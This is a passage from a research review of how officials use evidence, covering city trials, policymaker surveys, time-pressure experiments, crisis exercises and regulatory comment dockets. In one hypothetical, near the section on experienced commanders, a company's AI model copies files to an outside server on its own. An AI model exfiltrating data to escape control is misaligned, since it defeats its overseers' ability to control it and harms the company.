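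These cities had already overcome most of the usual obstacles. The messages were cheap, and city staff had helped design them and had dealt with legal and political objections before the trials began. Staff had not forgotten the results either. Years later, those who remembered their trial's results recalled them correctly in 14 of 15 cases. The table shows how often cities adopted a new message in different circumstances.

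| Comparison | Adoption rate | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the trial | Statistically significant improvement: 30% | Change for the worse: 25% |
| Size of the effect | Largest third: 38% | Smallest third: 17% |
| Size of the city | Larger: 32% | Smaller: 22% |
| City's contact person for the trial | Still employed there: 33% | Had left: 19% |
| Type of message | Changed an existing one: 67% | New: 12% |

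Only the last comparison shows a large and clear difference. With just 73 trials, the gap between trials with large and small effects could easily be due to chance. DellaVigna and colleagues had asked academics and behavioural specialists to predict the results. The forecasters expected existing messages to have an advantage of 11 percentage points, but the actual advantage was 55 points.

The likely explanation is that adopting a new message takes two decisions. A city must first decide to send a message, which means finding staff and setting up a routine, and then choose the wording. A city that already sends the letter only has to change the wording. Cities that failed to adopt a new message stopped sending anything, rather than choosing other wording. Printing costs do not explain the gap between new and existing messages, since the pattern was much the same online. Differences in how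 well cities are run do not seem to explain it either, because the gap also appeared between trials in the same city. However, the researchers did not choose at random which messages would be new, so some unseen difference between new and existing messages could still be responsible.

DellaVigna and colleagues also asked city employees what would help them most to adopt successful messages. They most wanted decision-makers to make it a priority, ahead of logistical support, money or training. Stronger evidence and simple reminders came last. The researchers estimate that the cities got only a third of the improvement they would have had by adopting every message that worked. They also re-analysed the Brazilian data and found that evidence was more likely to persuade municipalities that were already sending taxpayers a letter than those that were not, though they note that another explanation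 is possible.

### How officials weigh evidence

When officials only have to recommend a programme, the results of its evaluation matter far more to them. Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) surveyed 1,713 local officials across the US in November 2025 for *What policymakers want*, a brief from Harvard's People Lab. Participants saw pairs of imaginary programmes, such as ones to reduce evictions, and said which, if any, they would recommend. The researchers randomly varied 15 features of the programmes and their evaluations to estimate how much each mattered. Officials were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. They were 8.9 points more likely to recommend a programme with political support than one facing political opposition, and 5.4 points more likely to recommend one that could build on existing processes.

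The quality of the evidence had little effect on officials' recommendations. They were only 2.2 points more likely to recommend a programme when the evidence came from a randomised experiment rather than a focus group, a difference that could be due to chance. Increasing the number of people in the evaluation from 20 to 5,000 raised that likelihood by 3.2 points. Officials also rated the same kind of study as more trustworthy when it reported a large effect, which is dangerous because small or badly designed studies can produce large effects by accident.

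Spohn and colleagues then used an AI model to check what nearly 16,000 research documents report. About 88% described the evaluation method, but only about 30% gave the programme's cost and fewer than 12% discussed its political context. Researchers who want officials to use their findings could add both without weakening the study. Telling officials less about the method would be a mistake, though, because the survey suggests they need more help judging it.

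This survey probably contradicts the evidence from the 30 cities, where a trial's result made little difference to adoption, less than it appears to. The cities' messages all had fairly modest effects, and cities seemed somewhat more likely to adopt the most effective ones. A survey participant can also recommend a programme without having to find anyone to run it. Only 0.7% of the officials Spohn and colleagues emailed took part, so the participants may have been unusually interested in evidence.

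Officials also tend to underestimate how much more valuable one programme is than another. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked 191 US federal officials the most they would pay to fund various imaginary programmes. The researchers varied how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it achieved its final goal or only a step towards it. If officials had valued programmes in proportion to their impact, a 10% larger impact would have raised the amount they would pay by 10%. The actual increase was about 3.3%. At that rate, officials would pay only about twice as much for a programme that did ten times as much good. They may have had other reasons to value a programme, such as its political appeal, but simple aids made them considerably more sensitive to impact. When Toma and Bell showed officials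 the yearly cost per person helped, a 10% larger impact raised the amount by about 5.3%. Showing two versions of a programme side by side worked slightly better.

Such aids could be especially useful in urgent decisions, because researchers can prepare them in advance and officials can read them in seconds. For example, a table of the expected harm from each option would save a minister from having to calculate it.

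Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, compared how people changed their minds with how they should have. The correct rule, from Bayesian statistics, is:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study's result − old estimate)

The weight k depends on how uncertain each estimate is, measured by its variance:

k = variance of old estimate / (variance of old estimate + variance of study's result)

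Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 3 percentage points, and a study finds an increase of 5. If her estimate and the study's have the same variance, k is one half, and she should now expect 4. If the study's variance is four times hers, k is one fifth, and she should expect 3.4.

Vivalt and Coville tested about 400 policymakers, aid staff and researchers, mostly at events and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants estimated a programme's effect, saw invented results that were better or worse than they expected, and then gave new estimates. They changed their estimates more after good news than after equally bad news. There was also some less consistent evidence that they paid too little attention to how precise the results were. In Vivalt and Coville's simulations, after six typical studies a person with both biases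 would expect enrolment to rise by about 4.5 percentage points when the correct estimate was 4.1, and would be overconfident, with a range of likely values 31% too narrow. Policymakers began with higher and more confident expectations than researchers, although they knew less about the programmes. But researchers showed similar biases when they saw new results, so asking an expert does not necessarily solve the problem.

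These biases would be worrying in AI policy. An official who gives too much weight to good news and too little to uncertainty could take far too much reassurance from a rushed safety test with no bad results.

The results did affect participants' choices. In another part of the experiment, Vivalt and Coville asked 308 people to divide a small sum between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and carried out one person's choice. Participants who saw results for cash transfers that were 1 percentage point better gave that programme 7.1 percentage points more of the money. Those who saw less precise results gave it 8.4 percentage points less. Participants therefore took some account of uncertainty, but probably less than they should have.

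Officials may also prefer a programme recommended by someone who knows their country to one with better results elsewhere. In Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024), *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, 172 policymakers and aid staff chose between hypothetical programmes to raise school enrolment. Policymakers would accept a gain 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme, though this estimate is uncertain and narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. They would accept a gain 6.4 points smaller if the evaluation came from their own country instead of another part of the world. Both figures exceed the gain from a typical cash-transfer programme, which raises enrolment by about 5 points.

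Officials can be sensible to prefer local evidence, because a programme that works in one country may fail in another. It is less clear that they should trust local experts, because researchers disagree about how well such experts predict results. When a government has to decide about a new AI model, there may be no local evaluation, which could give a local adviser a lot of influence whether or not the advice is good.

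### Misreading the evidence

Officials can also draw the wrong conclusion from accurate data. In an invented example, 300 hospitals adopt an AI scheduling tool and 125 do not. Waiting times improve at 225 of the hospitals with the tool and get worse at 75. At the hospitals without it, they improve at 105 and get worse at 20. Waiting times therefore improve at a smaller share of the hospitals with the tool (75%) than of those without it (84%). An official could still think the tool was a success, because far more of the hospitals using it improved than got worse.

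Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, gave a puzzle of this kind to staff of the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development. Some participants read that the numbers came from a skin cream trial, and 65% of them interpreted the data correctly. Others read that the same numbers showed how poor people's incomes changed after a rise in the minimum wage, and only 45% of them were correct, less than the 50% expected from guessing.

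Politics explains only part of this overall gap of 20 percentage points. When the data went against their views on inequality, people with the most extreme views were 6 or 7 points less likely to be correct than people with neutral views. In the skin-cream version, their politics made no difference. The minimum-wage question also described a more complicated situation, which may have confused people whatever their politics.

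These results, like the experiments on politicians that The Living Library summarises, are hard to reconcile with Lee's finding that officials accept unwelcome evidence. One possible reason is that Lee told officials what experts had concluded, while Banuri and colleagues made people work out the conclusion from a table. People can more easily reach the conclusion they prefer when they have to interpret the numbers themselves. If this is right, researchers should state their conclusion plainly rather than leave officials to work it out from the data.

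Wording can affect decisions even when nobody makes an arithmetic mistake. Banuri and colleagues also asked staff to choose between two treatments for a disease expected to infect 12,000 people. One would save 4,000 people for certain, while the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. When the question described the options in terms of lives saved, 22% chose the gamble, compared with 65% when it described the same options in terms of deaths. Anyone briefing a minister on a dangerous AI model faces the same choice of wording, and could give both descriptions to avoid pushing her towards either option.

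Discussing the evidence with colleagues does not reliably help. Banuri and colleagues had 81 economists from the UK department answer the questions alone in the morning, and most of them answered again in pairs in the afternoon. The pairs interpreted the data correctly somewhat more often, though they may have benefited from seeing the question twice, and they were just as sensitive to the wording of the disease question. Metzger, Svoronos and Khan (2020), in *Policy Decisions and Evidence Use among Civil Servants*, gave senior civil servants in Pakistan a task that required them to use data, first alone and then in groups. The groups did not do significantly better than the individuals, though they could have if they had made better use of what each member knew. Inviting an AI expert to a crisis meeting may therefore achieve little unless someone makes sure the expert shares what they know.

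### When information makes a difference

These experiments show that information, and not only politics, can affect what officials do. It led legislators to support bills, and mayors to send letters, when they otherwise would not have. But conditions in both cases were favourable to this kind of influence. Few people have a firm opinion about credit limits on scholarships for trainee officers, or a reason to object to a letter that brings in taxes. The information came from people with no obvious stake in the decision, and acting on it took little effort. The effect disappeared when an advocate delivered the same kind of briefing, and cities usually let a successful message lapse when they had to set up a new routine to send it.

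This suggests that researchers often focus on the wrong obstacle. A more rigorous study is more likely to be correct, but it may do little to persuade officials, who barely distinguish good methods from bad ones. Officials may be more likely to act on a sound finding if it comes from a messenger they trust, has the backing of someone senior, or fits into something the organisation already does. These methods would work just as well for an unsound finding, so there is good reason for experts to check it first.

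A change in an official's behaviour is also not necessarily a better decision. Zelizer's briefings won support for bills, but nobody knows whether the state would have been better off if more of those bills had passed. DellaVigna and colleagues come closer to measuring whether decisions improved, because the trials showed which messages worked, so a city that dropped a successful one probably lost a benefit. Studies that ask questions with correct answers, such as the one by Banuri and colleagues, can show whether people understood the evidence, but not whether they would have chosen well in their jobs.

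Most of these officials were also making unhurried choices in settled policy fields, where people broadly agree on the problem and can measure whether a programme works. Research could have more or less influence on urgent decisions about AI. Officials who have not yet formed an opinion about a new model may be easier to persuade, much as legislators from states without AI laws were more likely to engage with the emails. But the companies involved have a lot at stake, and few governments have established procedures for acting on what they learn. A regulator that already reviews every new model before release could add a test to that review within days, but one without such a review would first have to find the staff, money and legal authority. Most of the 30 cities did not keep up even a change as small as a new letter, though they had a year or more to do it.

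## Studies of advice and judgement under time pressure

Most of the officials in these experiments could respond when it suited them, but a deadline can change how much people read, whether they listen to advice and whether they decide at all. Psychologists have studied these effects for decades, mostly with students who had a few seconds to choose between small sums of money.

### How people search when time is short

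Suppose criminals are using a company's AI model to run scams, and the company's managers can respond in four ways. They care most about how much harm a response stops, then about sparing honest users, then about how soon engineers can put it in place. The table gives each response an invented score out of 10 on each consideration, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Response | Stops harm (0.6) | Spares honest users (0.3) | Speed (0.1) | Weighted total |
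|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn users | 2 | 10 | 9 | 5.1 |
| Block new accounts | 4 | 7 | 8 | 5.3 |
| Shut the model down | 10 | 0 | 9 | 6.9 |
| Check users' identity | 8 | 7 | 4 | 7.3 |

With plenty of time, the managers can look up all 12 scores, total them and choose identity checks. A simpler rule, elimination by aspects, starts with the most important consideration and drops every option that does badly on it, then does the same with the next. With a cut-off of 5, the managers would drop the first two responses for stopping too little harm and the shutdown for hurting honest users. This would leave identity checks after they had looked up only six scores. If they instead worked down the table using the full method and ran out of time after six scores, they would have seen scores for only the two worst responses.

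Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, compared such rules in a computer simulation. They measured accuracy by how far a choice improved on picking at random:

relative accuracy = (value of the choice − average value of a random choice) / (value of the best choice − average value of a random choice)

In the scam example, a random choice is worth 6.15 on average, so shutting the model down would score (6.9 − 6.15) / (7.3 − 6.15), or about 0.65. The full method always scores 1 with unlimited time. Payne and colleagues then limited each rule to 50 mental steps, such as reading a number or comparing two numbers. Under this limit, elimination by aspects was the most accurate rule in three of the four types of problem they tried. Its average accuracy fell only from 0.69 to 0.56, while the full method's accuracy fell much further.

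They also tested 16 students at Duke University. Each student made 40 choices, each time picking one of four gambles that paid between one cent and $9.99. The probabilities and payoffs were hidden behind boxes on a screen, and a student could open only one box at a time. Students had unlimited time for half of the choices and 15 seconds for each of the others. At the end, each student played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

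Under the time limit, students opened about 17 boxes per choice instead of 35, and spent 0.49 seconds on each instead of 0.67. They spent a slightly larger share of their time on the most likely outcome. They also compared gambles one outcome at a time more often, much as elimination by aspects requires, although this change was not quite statistically significant. Their accuracy fell from 0.62 to 0.48. Nearly all of the loss came in the first 20 problems, and by the last 20 they did about as well with the deadline as without it.

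Another ten students had 25 seconds instead of 15. They worked faster and may have concentrated a little more on the most likely outcome, but they did not switch to a simpler rule, and their overall accuracy did not fall significantly. Payne and colleagues suggest that people first speed up, then filter out less important information, and switch rules only when the pressure is severe. This order is plausible, but they inferred it from two small groups and did not observe anyone following it as a deadline tightened.

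One lesson for anyone briefing a minister is to compare all the options on the most important consideration before describing any of them in detail. The students' need for practice is less encouraging, because a minister seldom faces the same kind of crisis 20 times.

Hurrying does not always make decisions worse. *Time-pressure effects on performance in a base-rate task* reports two experiments in which people learnt to predict outcomes from cues. Time pressure improved performance in one of four comparisons, harmed it in another and made no difference in the other two. Taking longer can also lead to worse results. *When time is money* reports experiments in which delay reduced what people could earn. Those who aimed for accuracy had lower expected earnings than those who aimed to save effort. A company whose model is helping attackers is in a similar position, because the attacks continue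 while its staff analyse them.

### Leaving free information unread

People in a hurry may also ignore free information. Jarke-Neuert and Lohse (2022), in *I'm in a hurry, I don't want to know!*, gave 212 students in Germany a choice between €8 and €5 for themselves. If they took the €8, another participant would get €2 instead of €5, but students could learn this only by clicking a button. Without a time limit, 58% clicked it. When students had eight seconds and lost €1 for taking longer, only 26% did. The share who took the €8 rose from 66% to 87%, mostly because more of them chose without clicking.

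Time pressure had no clear effect on selfishness among other students who could see both people's payments from the start. Of these students, 59% took the €8 under a five-second limit and 53% took it without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Perhaps the deadline gave students an excuse not to find out whether they were hurting someone. To test this, Jarke-Neuert and Lohse ran a second experiment online with 232 people in the UK. For some of them, the button revealed their own payment and not the other person's, so they needed no excuse. Even so, the share who clicked fell from 67% to 29% under time pressure. Jarke-Neuert and Lohse conclude that hurried people avoid information that might force them to weigh their own interests against someone else's, because this takes time. Or people may have skipped the extra numbers simply because they had so few seconds to read them.

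Ministers have more than eight seconds to decide, but an official with an hour to read 300 pages can spend only 12 seconds on each page. Researchers should not expect a hurried minister to open an annex. If an AI model could harm people who have no say in the decision, researchers should put the estimate of that harm next to the options.

### Who runs out of time

People differ a lot in how they handle deadlines. In *Risk, time pressure, and selection effects* (2018), Kocher, Schindler and colleagues asked 379 people in Munich, mostly students, to make 48 choices between gambles. Half the choices had tight time limits, with 120 seconds for one set of 12 and 80 seconds for another, and participants could divide the time within each set as they wished. An unanswered question counted as the worst possible result.

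Ninety participants ran out of time at least once. When they had plenty of time, they chose better than the other participants, with an average expected loss of €1.08 per choice compared with €1.21. Under time pressure, their average expected loss was €2.29, compared with €1.22 for the others. They still did better on the early questions but spent so long on them that they left later ones unanswered.

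An experimenter who discarded everyone who missed the deadline would therefore lose some of the most careful people. Kocher and colleagues cite research on cooperation in which such exclusions removed about half of the participants. Selection also matters when applying these results to governments. People who cope badly with deadlines may avoid jobs with many of them, so ministers may do better than the average student. But politicians also rise for other reasons, such as loyalty or skill at campaigning, and someone who does excellent work on slow policy questions may do badly in an emergency. A chair who sets a time limit for each question could help people like the 90 who ran out of time.

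### Taking advice in a hurry

Research can help a hurried official who hasn't read it if she takes advice from someone who has. Psychologists often study how people use advice by asking them for an estimate, showing them an adviser's estimate and letting them revise their own. They then calculate how much weight each person gave the advice, where 0.5 means moving halfway to the adviser's estimate. This weight works like k in Vivalt and Coville's formula.

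Suppose the regulator from the earlier example thinks an AI model has a 20% chance of causing serious harm, and a tester with equally good evidence puts it at 50%. If she gives the tester's estimate a weight of 0.5, her new estimate is 35%, which is above her threshold of 30%, so she should restrict the model. If she gives it a weight of 0.3, her new estimate is 29% and she doesn't restrict it.

*Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) notes that people who receive advice generally stay too close to their first opinion, but most of this evidence comes from laboratory experiments on students who had little or nothing at stake. Small experiments have had mixed results on whether a time limit makes people rely more on advice.

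In theory, good advice should help more under time pressure. Suppose an official judging whether a model is safe would be right 70% of the time with a week to decide, but only 60% with an hour. An adviser who has already studied the question would be right 75% of the time either way. Following the adviser would then improve the official's accuracy by 5 percentage points with a week and by 15 with an hour. But this depends on the adviser having studied the question beforehand. One who first heard of it an hour ago may do no better than the official, who may not have time to find out which kind of adviser she has.

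### Experienced commanders and unfamiliar crises

*Decision inertia* (Alison, Power and colleagues, 2015) describes the psychologist Gary Klein's interviews with expert firefighters, who make hurried decisions for a living. Klein found that they tend not to compare options. An experienced commander recognises a fire as a familiar type and thinks of a plan that usually works. She imagines carrying it out, and if she foresees a problem, she changes the plan or considers another. She acts on the first plan that seems good enough.

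A paper comparing five options may be of little use to someone who decides this way. Research could help her more by preparing her to recognise more kinds of case before the emergency, or by showing her during it that the case is not what it appears to be.

Klein's work is better evidence of how experts decide than of how often they are right. Alison and colleagues explain that researchers in his tradition, naturalistic decision-making, study people in real settings and reject labelling decisions right or wrong. Klein has also set limits on when to trust this kind of judgement. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), he and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of judgement, agreed that people develop skilled intuition only if their surroundings are regular enough to learn from and they get enough practice and feedback.

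Leaders dealing with advanced AI often lack both clear feedback on their decisions and stable conditions to learn from. A firefighter soon finds out whether the water put the fire out, but a chief executive who delays a model and sees no disaster does not learn whether the delay prevented one. The models also change quickly, so last year's experience may mislead her.

Still, parts of an AI emergency may be familiar. Suppose a security engineer notices that her company's model is copying files to an outside server. If she has dealt with many break-ins, she will know how to cut the connection and preserve the records, and she should probably do so at once. But because of that experience, she may look for a human intruder when the model started the transfer itself. She also can't predict from past break-ins how the model will behave once people begin to investigate. She needs earlier test results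 and help from people who have studied the model, and even they may not know.

### When nobody sets a deadline

Having no deadline can also cause trouble. In more than 15 years of studying emergency services, Alison and colleagues noticed that even experienced people often fail to act when a decision is difficult. They call this decision inertia, in which people keep deliberating with little or no chance of learning anything new. To examine the problem, Power and Alison interviewed 31 police, fire and ambulance commanders in the UK for *Redundant Deliberation About Negative Consequences* (2017). In a later article, *Decision Inertia in Critical Incidents* (2019), they describe people going back and forth between assessing the situation, thinking of options and evaluating them until it is too late to act. They think this also happens in complex political interventions.

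Alison and colleagues looked for decision inertia in a two-day exercise with 194 experienced responders from 14 agencies. In the scenario, two aeroplanes crashed over a city, one into a residential tower and the other into a power station. Five outside experts identified six issues that the agencies needed to settle together. On four, at least half of the messages went between agencies. On the other two, sharing out resources and sorting casualties for treatment, the agencies mostly looked for information about their own operations and failed to coordinate. Only these two issues had no deadline, involved more than two agencies and lacked a clear goal from senior commanders.

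The lack of a deadline did not cause trouble by itself. The agencies also had no deadline for choosing a reception centre or handing control to the local authority, but they communicated well about both. Each of those decisions involved only two agencies and had a clear goal. Six issues are too few to show which obstacle mattered most, and the overall relationship between the number of obstacles and the amount of contact was not statistically significant. The researchers counted messages, which are only an indirect sign of whether the agencies made good decisions.

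Governments dealing with AI will recognise these conditions. Several ministries may have an interest in a risk with no date attached, and no one may have set a common aim. If officials in each ministry keep asking their staff for more analysis, another study may only prolong the delay. Researchers could do more good by proposing a date for the decision, a person to make it and a default action if the date passes. An if-then commitment can serve the same purpose, because it settles in advance what will count as enough evidence.

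### Probabilities on a one-page briefing

If a minister will read only one page, its writer has to express uncertainty in few words. Words like "likely" are easy to read but mean different things to different people. In 1951, US intelligence analysts agreed to describe an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%. The regulator could not tell from such a phrase whether the odds were above her 30% threshold.

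*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) used survey experiments with national security professionals to test some officials' concerns that numbers make an estimate seem more certain than it is and could encourage leaders to act recklessly. Participants who received probabilities as numbers instead of words were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information. But when participants had to estimate the probabilities themselves, stating them as numbers made overconfidence worse, especially among those who were worst at estimating.

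The experiments suggest that a briefing should give probabilities as numbers, estimated by people with a good record of doing so. It should also give the deadline for the decision. Otherwise, a minister who becomes more willing to gather information may wait for something that cannot arrive in time. The experiments used hypothetical decisions, so numbers may have a different effect in a real emergency.

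A briefing writer with room for one more number could include the probability at which the best choice would change. For example, the writer might report that experts put the chance of serious harm between 10% and 25%, and that restricting the model makes sense only above 30%. A minister who trusts that range and accepts the assumptions behind the threshold can then see that the experts' disagreement does not affect her decision.

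### Exercises for AI crises

Few leaders have experienced an AI emergency, so several organisations run tabletop exercises where people can practise. Players take roles, such as the head of a government or an AI company, and respond to events that a facilitator describes. In exercises run by RAND, an American research organisation, players have acted as senior US national security officials responding to an AI crisis.

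In the game Intelligence Rising, players represent governments and companies over a longer period as AI advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, describes what facilitators observed in 43 games over four years. Racing to develop AI tended to make the situation less stable. Players often reached international agreements but had difficulty making them robust, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. These patterns are suggestive, but they depend partly on the game's rules, and the observers were also running the games.

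Exercises can also produce ideas about a crisis, as well as letting people practise for one, though those ideas may be wrong. *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, draws on about 25 tabletop exercises used to think through how governments and companies might behave.

Exercises are most clearly useful for finding practical problems that officials can fix before a real emergency. Players may discover that nobody knows who can order a company to shut down a model, or that two agencies have no secure way to talk. It is much harder to show that players make better decisions afterwards. Researchers would need to compare them with similar officials who did not play, and the facilitators' account of Intelligence Rising does not include such a comparison. A player's report that an exercise changed how she thinks about AI is at best evidence of conceptual use.

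### From students and firefighters to ministers

Maule and Summers (2016), in *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making*, asked 220 experienced professionals, mostly managers and directors, how they had handled a recent hurried decision at work. The professionals most often reported working longer and concentrating on the most important information. They also relied on intuition, worked faster and got help from other people, and usually combined several of these methods. They were least likely to ignore or renegotiate the deadline. Students in laboratory experiments cannot work late or call a colleague, so these experiments may exaggerate how much a deadline harms decisions. However, the study relied on what people remembered and did not measure whether they had decided well.

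Experience may protect people from some errors but not others. Paulus, de Vries and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of cognitive bias on crisis decision-making*, gave similar online tests to 460 members of the public, 50 government and non-profit workers, and 21 crisis experts who had over ten years' experience on average. The experts were the least biased overall. But when choosing a response to COVID-19, nine of the 12 experts who saw the options described in terms of lives saved preferred the certain option, compared with two of the nine who saw them described in terms of lives lost. An irrelevant high or low figure also affected the experts' estimates of available resources. With only 21 experts, the study was too small to measure precisely how much experience helps, and it did not compare different deadlines.

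The student experiments probably apply to ministers in one basic respect, because anyone with too little time has to leave something unread. But they are a poor guide to how much a minister will miss, since ministers have staff to read for them. Studies of firefighters show what people can learn from repeated practice with clear feedback, which few ministers get. People who take part in exercises may hold the right jobs, but they don't lose an election or their company's money if they choose badly in a game.

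None of these studies randomly varied both the research that senior officials received and the time they had to decide, so they cannot show whether research that improves a decision when an official has a month would still improve it when she has a day. A tabletop exercise would be a good way to test this. Organisers could give a research summary to a randomly chosen half of the teams and vary how long teams in each half had to decide. Judges who did not know which teams had the summary could then score the decisions. The organisers would need many teams, because with only a few dozen they could easily miss anything but a large effect.

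## What citations, public comments and interviews show about influence

Researchers can search the records of real decisions for signs that officials used research. The US federal government publishes many of these records. Before an agency issues a binding rule, it usually has to publish a proposal, let anyone comment on it and consider the comments. Agencies also ask for comments when they are only gathering information. In both cases the notice and comments normally go into a public file called a docket, so outsiders can see what people told an agency about AI and, if the agency later made a rule, compare the comments with it.

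### The evidence commenters supply

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied the evidence that commenters gave US regulators. They searched federal notices for terms such as "large language model" and kept 40 dockets from 10 agencies. Each docket was strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. They started with 13,698 comments and dropped near-identical letters from mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals. This left 2,664 comments.

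The researchers marked the citations in about 100 comments by hand, then had an AI model extract citations from the whole set. Judged against the hand-marked comments, about 80% of the model's extractions were correct, and it found between 81% and 90% of the citations that people had marked. The researchers sorted 26,540 citations by type, using fixed rules where possible and a second AI model for many of the rest. More than half were to websites, including news articles, and about a fifth were to research articles.

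Businesses were the largest group of commenters, but they cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. The table compares comments of equal length, with the rate for businesses set at 1.

| Commenter | All citations | Research articles |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 1 | 1 |
| University | 2.4 | About 8 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Government body | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 1.1 |
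| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Some scholars worry that AI companies will gain control over regulators by supplying more technical information than anyone else can. Tran and colleagues found little sign of this in the comments alone. But a company's most valuable information may be its unpublished test results, which it can describe without citing anything. Companies can also reach officials through lobbying and testimony to Congress, neither of which appears in a docket.

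Of 779 commenters, 56% cited their own organisation's work at least once, but only 38 of them accounted for 55% of all such citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions. An official who saw the same finding in several dockets could mistake one organisation's view for wide agreement. But citing one's own work can be reasonable, for example when a laboratory has run the only tests of a model.

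About 42% of the citations to research articles were to preprints, which are papers released before peer review. In AI policy documents, the share rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024, according to figures from Suh and Byrne that Tran and colleagues quote. Officials can read findings sooner in preprints, which matters when a decision is urgent, but they have to judge the methods themselves. The officials whom Spohn and colleagues surveyed gave little weight to differences in method.

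Tran and colleagues describe civil society groups as "honest brokers", who widen the range of options a regulator considers, and businesses as "issue advocates", who narrow it. The number of citations is weak evidence for this distinction, because a group can cite 50 papers that all favour the same option. The researchers did not record which options a comment supported, or whether the commenter relied on a cited study or attacked it. They also did not check what the agencies did with the evidence, and many of the dockets have not led to a regulation. Their study therefore measures how much research people supplied, which officials may not have read.

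### What agencies do with comments

An agency may cite a comment without following it. Love (2026), in *Hearing, not heeding*, used text analysis to track changes in the binding provisions of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, separately from the preambles where agencies explain their reasons. About two-thirds of the times agencies cited a comment, they did not change the binding text in response. They regularly cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups.

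Suppose an agency proposes that AI companies report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a university asks for 24. The agency might cite the university's comment, explain that early reports would contain too many errors, and keep the limit at 72. Anyone counting citations would record this as a success for the university. Agencies write such replies because courts check whether they have responded adequately to significant comments. Love argues that they cite comments mainly to build a record they can defend in court. But *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, credits the duty with making agencies' decisions more careful and better informed. An official who has to answer an objection in writing may think harder about the rule, even if the text stays the same.

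Love's finding casts doubt on studies that treat a citation as a sign of agreement. Kinnard (2026) used citations in final rules to measure how the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, responded to comments from members of Congress. The commission responded more to higher-quality comments, but no more to powerful members than to others. Some of those citations may have appeared in careful rejections of well-argued comments.

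Comparing the wording of comments and rules gives better evidence. *DOCKET* (2026), a set of tests for AI tools that help with policy comments, used an AI model to classify 1,000 pairs, each matching a comment with a provision that was changed or added between the proposed and final rule. The model judged that the final rule adopted specific phrasing from the comment in 13.8% of pairs, that the agency addressed the commenter's concern in its own words in 15.8%, that it rejected the suggestion in 35.4%, and that the comment and provision only shared a topic in the remaining 35%. A human checker confirmed 80% of the cases of adopted phrasing. The first two rates would probably be lower for comments in general, because the sample left out provisions that stayed the same.

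A change that matches a comment may also have another cause. Several commenters may have asked for the same thing, or the agency's own lawyers may have insisted on it. Leahey reports in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* that most of what agencies propose does not reach the final rule, so some changes will match a comment by chance. Comments can also have an effect without changing the proposed rule. If the agency in the example had been about to relax its limit to a week, and a comment persuaded it to stay at 72 hours, the proposed and final rules would be identical.

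In a survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, 49 of 52 agency offices said that public comments had led to at least some substantive changes to final rules between 2013 and 2017 (regreport.info, *GAO report*, 2020). This is compatible with Love's finding, since an office could make two such changes in five years and reject every other request. The offices also had a reason to say so, because the law requires them to consider comments.

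Agencies seem to grant small requests more often than large ones. *When Will They Listen?*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised about rules with large economic effects. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, while substantive requests succeeded significantly less often. Counting successful comments would therefore overstate how often comments change policy.

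In *Who Gets Heeded?*, a study of environmental rules, Fan and Yao (2026) argue that the main inequality between commenters arises before the agency responds. Commenters usually want to change a particular obligation, such as a threshold, an exemption or a deadline, which they must first find and understand. If the same is true of AI rules, a researcher who sends a general paper on AI risk may achieve less than one who identifies the clause that would fail and explains why.

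### Research that only one party cites

Citations in political documents can reflect the people citing more than the research they cite. Furnas, LaPira and Wang, in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (2025), examined about 49,000 documents from congressional committees and 191,000 from 121 think tanks that lean left or right. Only 5 to 6% of the scientific papers cited in these documents were cited by both sides.

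This figure exaggerates the division, because a paper with a single citation cannot have one from each side. Furnas and colleagues estimated that the overlap would have been 12 to 13% if party had made no difference to which papers people cited. Among papers with at least two citations, the overlap was 31% in Congress, compared with an expected 59%, and 21% among think tanks, compared with an expected 51%. A follow-up by Furnas and Wang (2026), *Bipartisan cited science is rare unevenly distributed and disproportionately influential*, reports an overall overlap of 6.7%, compared with an expected 14.1%.

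The political left and right cite different papers even when they write about the same policy. A left-leaning and a right-leaning think tank each published a document on the minimum wage, and only one of the 62 papers they cited appeared in both. The left-leaning think tank cited several papers on how a minimum wage affects different groups, while the right-leaning one cited almost only research on jobs. Party control also affects how much science a committee cites. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, its documents contained an average of 196 more citations to science in the following two-year term.

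This pattern would appear if politicians chose their position first and looked for studies afterwards, which is symbolic use, but also if each side took research seriously and asked different questions. A committee worried about unemployment, for example, has good reason to read about jobs. The committee documents also include witnesses' prepared statements, so a citation may come from a witness even if no committee member has read the paper. Furnas and colleagues do not separate substantive citations from strategic ones and leave that to later research. Their data cover all areas of policy up to 2021, so the divide over AI research could be narrower or wider.

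### Research that arrives through someone else

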